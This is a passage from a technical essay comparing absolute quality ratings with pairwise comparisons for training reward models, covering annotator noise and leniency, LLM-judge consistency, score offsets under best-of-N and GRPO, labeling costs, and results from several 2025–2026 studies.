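Here κ is a number below 1/4 that depends on how far apart the items can be relative to the noise. Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so which method is better depends on the noise and not on the amount of data. The theorem gives a very wide range for the error from comparing. Since 5/κ² is always above 80, the theorem guarantees that comparing is better only if scores are at least about nine times as noisy as comparisons. Comparing may be better at much lower noise levels, but the theorem doesn't show where the change happens.

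In Shah and colleagues' experiments, whether comparisons or scores were more accurate depended on the task. They estimated the true values from five people's judgments and repeated this 100 times. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, scores were slightly better, with an error of 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons.

None of this tests whether comparisons can recover an absolute level, because the theory fixes the average quality at zero and the researchers rescaled all estimates to run from −1 to 1 before measuring errors.

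### Language models are steadier when they rate, but they miss differences

Language-model judges don't fully follow the human pattern. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features change a judge's preference. They took pairs of responses and rewrote the one the judge preferred less to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. On average across four judge models, the preference switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses directly, and in 9% when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

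A judge that gives every response a 5 never switches, so a low rate of switching isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment. The researchers' other experiment is more convincing because it has a known answer. A program checked that both responses followed all the formatting instructions, so they deserved a tie. The judges gave the two responses equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Having to pick between two responses seems to draw judges' attention to differences that don't matter.

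Rating each response separately can also be unreliable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judge models rated the same response ten times, and at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent one. Ties were common, and two of the judges gave even rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. This leniency affects labels more than rankings, because lowering all the scores equally wouldn't change the order but could change most of the labels.

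*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings and pairwise choices from the same model. When Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters rated on a five-point scale, its ratings contradicted its pairwise choices on 23.3% of pairs. This figure includes pairs where one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner, so the comparable figure from Bansal and colleagues is 58%, not 17%. The rate may be lower because the researchers balanced the data so that every rating was equally common. They reduced it to 14.9% by having the judge use a finer scale and averaging the ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities, much as OPRM does.

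The same judge's preferences also contradicted each other in 15.2% of the small groups of responses tested, either by forming a cycle or by breaking the rule that if A ties with B and B with C, then A ties with C. Using the judge's probabilities to settle unclear comparisons reduced the share to 4.4%.

These results suggest that irrelevant style affects GPT-4o's labels less than it would affect comparisons, but that the labels often miss small differences in quality and may be too lenient overall. Preference pairs can restore the small differences, but they can't correct a standard that is too lenient.

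### Random error, different standards and real disagreement

Two annotators can give the same response different labels for reasons that need different remedies. A simple model of one annotator's rating is

rating = shared quality + generosity + personal taste + random error.

An annotator's generosity is the same for every response they judge. The effect of their taste depends on the response, for example on its length if they like long explanations. Random error changes with each judgment.

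| Source of the difference | How to detect it | Does it affect the annotator's own comparisons? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | the annotator changes the label when judging again | yes | more judgments |
| Generosity | one annotator's labels are higher on the same responses | no, it cancels | shared examples, or a correction for each annotator |
| Taste | annotators keep preferring different responses | yes | nothing, unless the developer decides whose taste counts |

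In Bansal and colleagues' data, people gave a large share of responses a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5 gave a 7 to fewer than 5%. A developer who defined good as a 7 would get many good labels from people and few from GPT-3.5, even if both ranked the responses in the same order.

Chen and colleagues distinguish errors from disagreement, but they don't distinguish differences in taste from differences in how strictly annotators label. They treat it as genuine subjective ambiguity when one annotator labels a pair good and normal and another labels it good and bad. It could also mean that both annotators see the same flaws in the second response, but one has a stricter standard. One pair of labels isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but a few dozen responses labeled by both annotators would be, because the stricter annotator would consistently give lower labels.

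### A strict and a lenient annotator

Take the two explanations of why ice floats. Both annotators prefer the full explanation to the thin one, but they disagree about both labels:

| Response | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | normal | good |
| Thin explanation | bad | normal |

Suppose the training data contains each annotator's judgments equally often. Every objective in the next table learns that the full explanation is better or at least scores it higher, but the level it learns varies. For squared error and the ordered logit, the table shows the effect of the labels alone:

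| Training objective | What it learns about the level |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, with or without weights from the labels | nothing (both annotators' pairs get weight 3) |
| Squared error with targets 2, 0 and −2 | the full explanation scores 1 and the thin one −1 |
| Ordered logit with shared cut-points | each response scores near the border between its two labels |
| OPRM without labels | nothing |
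| Region Tuning | the full explanation is half good and half normal, the thin one half normal and half bad |
| Region Flooding Tuning | any two normal ratings in the right order satisfy both annotators, such as 6 and 4 |

The last row relies on the triangle reconstructed earlier. Flooding removes the conflict by letting the model ignore the strict annotator's "bad" label and the lenient annotator's "good" label.

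Region Tuning keeps the conflict, but OPRM then treats the order as uncertain, even though both annotators are sure which response is better. The same thing happened with the strict and generous raters in the earlier example. The ordered logit can avoid this by giving each annotator separate cut-points, so that a single score per response explains all four labels.

A more serious problem arises if the annotators label different prompts. Suppose the strict annotator handles all the science questions and the lenient one all the history questions. Science responses then get lower labels than history responses of equal quality. Pairwise comparisons can't correct this, because they determine the rewards for each prompt x only up to a constant c(x). The labels set that constant, so the model learns rewards that are too low for science relative to history. Assigning prompts to annotators at random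 largely solves this, because a network that sees many similar prompts averages over both standards.

Using GPT-4o for every label removes differences between annotators, but GPT-4o may still apply different standards to different subjects. A developer can correct for uniform leniency by raising the cut-off for an acceptable response, but no single cut-off works if GPT-4o is lenient about history and strict about code.

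### What labels and comparisons cost

Chen and colleagues describe labels as a cheap addition to preference data but don't give a price. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 GPT-3.5 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. A comparison costs about twice as much because the model has to process the pair in both orders. Rating both responses in a pair therefore costs about as much as comparing them.

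Ratings become cheaper relative to pairwise comparisons as the number of responses per prompt grows. Rating five responses takes five queries and costs about 3 cents in total, while comparing every pair takes ten queries and costs about 13 cents. These are 2023 prices, but the cost ratio depends mainly on the number of queries.

Human judgments cost far more. Bansal and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons, an average of 17 cents per judgment, and didn't report separate costs for the two. At that rate, having two people label each of 31,000 role-play responses would cost about $10,000, and experts reading long dialogues would presumably charge more. The times Shah and colleagues recorded suggest that people make comparisons faster than they give exact scores, but none of these studies timed a choice between three labels.

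Before paying for a full set, a developer can measure the noise in a small pilot. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgments of each kind on items with known answers. For quality labels, several annotators should also label the same responses, then relabel some of them a week later. A few hundred labels would show whether the annotators are careless or merely have different standards, a problem that is much cheaper to fix than carelessness.

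## What an absolute score changes when the reward model is used

Quality labels are worth paying for only if the developer uses the level of the scores. Comparisons leave a reward model free to add any offset c(x) to all its scores for prompt x, and several common uses cancel that offset:

| Use | Does the offset matter? |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of N responses to one prompt | no |
| Reinforcement learning that subtracts a group's average score | no |
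| Accepting or refusing a response by a cut-off | yes |
| Choosing training examples across prompts | yes |
| Noticing that all N responses are bad | yes |

### Where the offset cancels

Best-of-N keeps the response with the highest score, and adding one number to all N scores doesn't change which is highest:

arg maxᵢ [r(x, yᵢ) + c(x)] = arg maxᵢ r(x, yᵢ).

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model in training the policy. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, the policy produces several responses to one prompt, and training raises or lowers the probability of each according to its advantage. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, who use GRPO to train an image generator, define the advantage as the score minus the group's average r̄, divided by the group's standard deviation s. The offset raises the score and the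 average equally and leaves s unchanged:

([rᵢ + c(x)] − [r̄ + c(x)]) / s = (rᵢ − r̄) / s.

Even without the subtraction, the offset wouldn't change which policy is best. The prompts don't depend on the policy, so the offset adds the same amount, the average of c(x), to every policy's expected score. Subtracting the group's average mainly makes training less noisy.

### Where the level matters

Suppose a developer accepts every response that scores at least t. Adding c(x) to the scores is equivalent to changing the cut-off to t − c(x), so each prompt gets its own cut-off that the developer doesn't know. In the example with ice and multiplication, a cut-off of 2 accepts only the full explanation under the first set of scores, but also accepts both wrong products under the second. Chen and colleagues describe the difficulty of setting a trusted acceptance threshold as a key limitation of Bradley-Terry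 scores.

Filtering across prompts fails in the same way. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring of those four responses as training data gets the two explanations of ice under the first set of scores and the two wrong products under the second. Some filters avoid this problem. Xu and colleagues, for example, select prompts by the range of scores within a group, and subtracting the lowest score from the highest cancels the offset. But a wide range doesn't show whether some of the responses are good or all of them are bad to different degrees.

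Comparisons can constrain the offset if they hold the response fixed and vary the prompt, because offsets don't cancel across prompts. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs from one image with a correct and an incorrect caption. A text version could pair the answer "408" with 17 × 24, where it is correct, and with 17 × 25, where it is wrong.

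These pairs made up 24% of their training data. On prompts that specify objects, counts and positions, 64.5% of the images the reward model picked as the best of 50 from the generator SD-Turbo matched the prompt, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward model. The offset doesn't affect which image is picked, so this gain must come from better ordering. Su and colleagues wanted the model's scores to depend on what an image shows, and they didn't test the level of those scores. The pairs would still leave one constant undetermined for the whole dataset, so setting a cut-off would require some absolute judgments.

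With a categorical reward model, the cut-off for accepting a response can depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a bad response is nine times as harmful as refusing an acceptable one, accepting is the better choice when 9 × P(bad) < 1 − P(bad), or P(bad) < 0.1. Under this rule, a response with probability 0.8 of a rating of 8 and 0.2 of a rating of 2 is refused, although its expected rating is 6.8, while a response that is certain to get a 6 is accepted. This rule works only if probabilities near 0.1 are accurate, which a low average calibration error doesn't guarantee.

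### Four wrong answers to one question

Suppose the policy gives four responses to 17 × 24, all of them bad. The scores here are invented, but the Bradley-Terry scores for 418 and 41 match the second set above:

| Response | Bradley-Terry score | OPRM rating, trained with labels | Advantage under either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418, with working | 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 41, no working | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4080, no working | 4 | 2 | 0 |
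| An off-topic reply | 3 | 1 | −1.41 |

Both reward models score answer 418 highest and give GRPO the same advantages, but only the OPRM ratings show that 418 is a bad answer. Four good answers rated 9, 8, 8 and 7 would also produce these advantages, so training reinforces 418 as strongly as it would the best of those four.

Promoting the least bad response can be useful. The answer 418 comes with a sound method, and a policy that learns to write out its working may soon get the product right. Noise is a greater danger, because ratings of 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1 would give the same advantages as 3, 2, 2 and 1, even if the small differences meant nothing. A developer with absolute scores can skip groups whose best rating is below 4, although this also removes the hardest prompts from training. A cut-off is more clearly useful when the developer uses best-of-4 to collect examples for the policy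 to imitate, because without one the policy learns to copy a wrong product.

The cut-off for a best-of-N winner should be stricter than for a single response. Suppose 5% of bad responses score above the cut-off. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of four bad responses scores above it is 19%, and with 32 bad responses it is 81%. Errors on similar responses are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but a developer should still test the cut-off on best-of-N winners.

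Chen and colleagues' role-play test measures how often the response that a reward model scores highest is not bad, but it doesn't measure whether the model gives that response a low score when it is bad. A better test would use only questions without an acceptable response and count how often the model's highest score is below 4.

### When good responses get nearly the same score

Training with labels pushed OPRM's scores toward the ends of its scale, which could leave too little difference among good responses. To see what this does to a policy, treat the policy as choosing among whole responses. Raising its raw output for response y changes the expected score at a rate of

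π(y) × [r(x, y) − average score],

where π(y) is the current probability of y. If two responses are equally likely, the rate for the better one is a quarter of the gap between their scores. The policy therefore learns slowly from small gaps.

Two of Chen and colleagues' example prompts show how the labels changed the gaps:

| | Bradley-Terry | OPRM | OPRM with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle: right answer over wrong one | 2.73 | 3.41 | 4.93 |
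| Grammar: fuller right answer over shorter one | 1.36 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| First gap divided by second | 2.0 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

The labels made the push toward the correct area 45% stronger and halved the push toward the fuller grammar answer. The developer may want this while the policy still makes many mistakes. Once most of its responses are good, most gaps will be between two good responses, as in the grammar example, and learning could slow.

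Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the better response over the worse one by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. Halving β would correct for all scores shrinking by half, but changing β can't correct for some gaps shrinking while others grow.

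Compressed scores affect GRPO differently because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. In a group of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 whatever the gap between the scores, so compression doesn't slow training. But the division also magnifies errors in the scores, which harms training if the errors haven't shrunk along with the gaps.

Chen and colleagues argue that a steep reward landscape helps reinforcement learning, but they trained no policy, so it is still only a prediction that compressed scores hurt training. One could test it by compressing the top of one reward model's scale without changing the order of any responses, then training one policy on the original scores and another on the compressed ones. Any difference in training speed or final quality would come from the spread of the scores alone.

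### Does the best policy depend on strength of preference?

The ratios of 2.0, 2.6 and 7.4 matter when a policy can't improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that pairwise comparisons aren't enough to settle such trade-offs. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 units to the developer, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable.

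No algorithm can always find the best available model from comparisons of responses to the same prompt. The proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts, and two possible developers who agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers give identical comparisons, so any algorithm chooses the same model for both, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them.

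The theorem concerns one developer's preferences among models. These preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and the preference between two models must not change when the developer mixes both with the same third model. Under these assumptions, a model's value is the sum of π(y|x) r(x, y) over prompts and responses. The theorem also has to cover every possible preference and every set of available models. If one available model gave the best response to every prompt, there would be no trade-off and comparisons would be enough.

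Trade-offs seem to occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimization, and for 27% of them the loss ended higher than it began.

The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it is narrower than the word "ordinal" suggests. A developer's answer to "would you rather correct the dose or the spelling?" is also an ordinal comparison, and it would settle the example, but the theorem excludes it. A Bradley-Terry model does infer how much better one response is than another from how often people choose each, but Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone prefers the corrected response whether the error is in spelling or medicine, so the frequencies don't show which correction matters more.

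The missing information the developer needs is how score gaps compare across prompts, not the level of the scores. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions represent the same preferences over models if they differ only by a common positive factor and an offset for each prompt. An offset changes the level of a prompt's scores but not the gaps between them.

They measure the gaps in money. For more than 25,000 pairs, annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, which took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. For an amount w, the loss is

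[r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w]².

The offset cancels here too, so a reward model trained on these amounts still couldn't support a cut-off. The method also assumes that money has the same value for every improvement, and nobody actually paid these amounts.

In one experiment, two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge the models as a whole. In another, Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model on the full dataset. Both compare direct preference optimization with a version that uses the stated amounts:

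| Result | Comparisons only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeller prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Gives the preferred response, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Gives the preferred response where the difference is style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the strongest evidence because it tests the quantity in the theorem. The other rows fit the idea that the amounts move effort from style to substance, but the final models are weak, and the Arena-Hard gain, from 3.8% to 5.9%, is small in absolute terms.

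Three coarse labels provide part of the information the argument depends on. If the medical response goes from bad to good and the stylistic changes are all between good responses, the right model scores higher on the labels. But a dangerous dose and a wrong capital city are both labelled bad, so the labels can't distinguish between them.

The labels also don't measure how far apart bad, normal and good are. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales for this reason, and *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that ordered rewards don't show how large the differences between them are. Suppose one policy raises a single response from bad to normal and another raises two responses from normal to good. If bad, normal and good are given values of 2, 5 and 8, the second policy gains more, 6 against 3. With values of 0, 7 and 8, the first gains more, 7 against 2. The developer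 has to supply these values, because neither the labels nor the comparisons contain them.

GRPO would discard much of the information about strength of preference because it divides rewards by each group's standard deviation. A large reward gap on a medical prompt then counts the same as a small gap on a stylistic one, so a developer who collects strengths of preference should avoid this division.

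### Pointwise and pairwise rewards for images and video

Two projects from 2026 trained image or video generators with both "pointwise" and "pairwise" reward models and reached opposite conclusions. Xu and colleagues preferred pointwise training. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, who generate videos of unusual driving situations, preferred pairwise training. The two projects use the terms for different designs:

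| | Xu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise model | learns people's scores from 1 to 5 | scores one image, learns from pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss |
| Pairwise model | scores one image, learns from pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss | looks at two images together and predicts the winner |
| Source of the pairs | human annotators | automatic degradation of the video |
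| Evidence | sample images | 95% against 91% accuracy on pairs, and sample images |

A Bradley-Terry model that scores one image at a time did worse than absolute scores in one project and worse than direct comparison in the other, so the results don't contradict each other. Neither project compared absolute scores with direct comparison.

Xu and colleagues' pointwise model resembles OPRM, since it assigns probabilities to five ratings and takes their weighted average. They credit its better images to the richer information in absolute scores. That may be right, but if they trained with the GRPO advantage above, the improvement would have to come from better ordering or better gaps between scores, not from the level of the scores. Some of the difference could also come from the annotation instructions, which differed between the two datasets. Annotators scored single images on quality and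 fidelity, but when comparing pairs, they had to put agreement with the prompt first and aesthetic appeal last.

Zhang and colleagues made their pairs by giving the video generator guidance for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. Less guidance produced worse-looking vehicles, so they could order each pair without human labels. Their pairwise model then compared 16 candidate videos with each other, and each video's reward depended on how often its vehicles won. Training on these rewards produced better-looking videos than training on pointwise scores. They attribute this to training magnifying tiny differences between pointwise scores.

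The pointwise model was unusually constrained because its scores lie between 0 and 1. Two scores can differ by at most 1, so the Bradley-Terry probability can't exceed σ(1), or 73%. The loss therefore never falls below 0.31, even for a perfect ranking, and training keeps pushing scores toward 0 and 1.

The overall level of the scores may have affected the result too. In the paper's training objective, as written, a reward above 0.5 makes the generator imitate a video, and a reward below 0.5 steers it away from that video. Win rates within a group can't average more than 0.5, but pointwise scores can. If all 16 scores were near 0.8, the generator would imitate all 16 videos. A constant added to every score usually cancels out, but it doesn't when reinforcement learning uses the raw scores as weights.

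Neither project answers the question for text. A fluent answer can contain an error that only a careful reader finds, whereas a blurred car is visibly worse than a sharp one. Comparing two responses might help a reader notice the error, or it might draw attention to irrelevant style, as it did for the language-model judges discussed earlier.

### Yes/no judgments of single criteria

For text, the closest evidence is *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), by some of the Nvidia researchers behind *HelpSteer2-Preference*. It replaces one overall quality label with yes/no judgments of single principles, such as clarity or accuracy of information. A language model extracted the judgments from human annotators' written feedback. Wang and colleagues dropped the 13.8% of judgments in which a principle was only partly fulfilled, because annotators mean different things by "partly". They also kept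 only principles that all three annotators had mentioned in similar words. This left around 100,000 of the about 1.2 million extracted judgments, or 33,000 after merging duplicates.

The reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its score is

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

A score of zero means that "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, so the scale has a natural cut-off. A developer can also require a "Yes" on accuracy, whatever the other scores are, so that good style can't make up for an invented date. The score also has no upper limit. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their scores are 4.6 and 6.9. OPRM could use the same formula with P(good) to spread out the scores of its best responses, but a higher score would then mean more confidence that a response is good, not necessarily that the response is better.

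Wang and colleagues compared this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data. JudgeBench, like RM-Bench, mostly tests whether a reward model prefers correct responses:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes/no, with a principle chosen for each part of the benchmark | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Yes/no, with accuracy as the principle throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 |
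| Yes/no, trained only on helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |

Much of the lead comes from specifying what the model should look for. When the same principle is used throughout, the lead on JudgeBench falls from 7.4 points to 2.0, which is about the sampling error on a few hundred pairs. The setup in the last row is the closest to a plain quality label, with "yes" for mostly or perfectly helpful responses and "no" for the rest, and it beats the Bradley-Terry model by 1.4 and 2.5 points. Absolute judgments therefore don't seem to hurt ordering here and may help a little.

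Wang and colleagues also trained a policy, starting from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3. On Arena Hard v2, a newer version of the benchmark above with a stronger opponent, the policy's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with yes/no rewards and to 47.5 with Bradley-Terry rewards. However, the yes/no rewards came from a version of the model that reasons step by step before it answers and takes roughly 100 times as long. The Bradley-Terry model gave its score immediately, so the reasoning may explain more of the difference in scores than the labels do.
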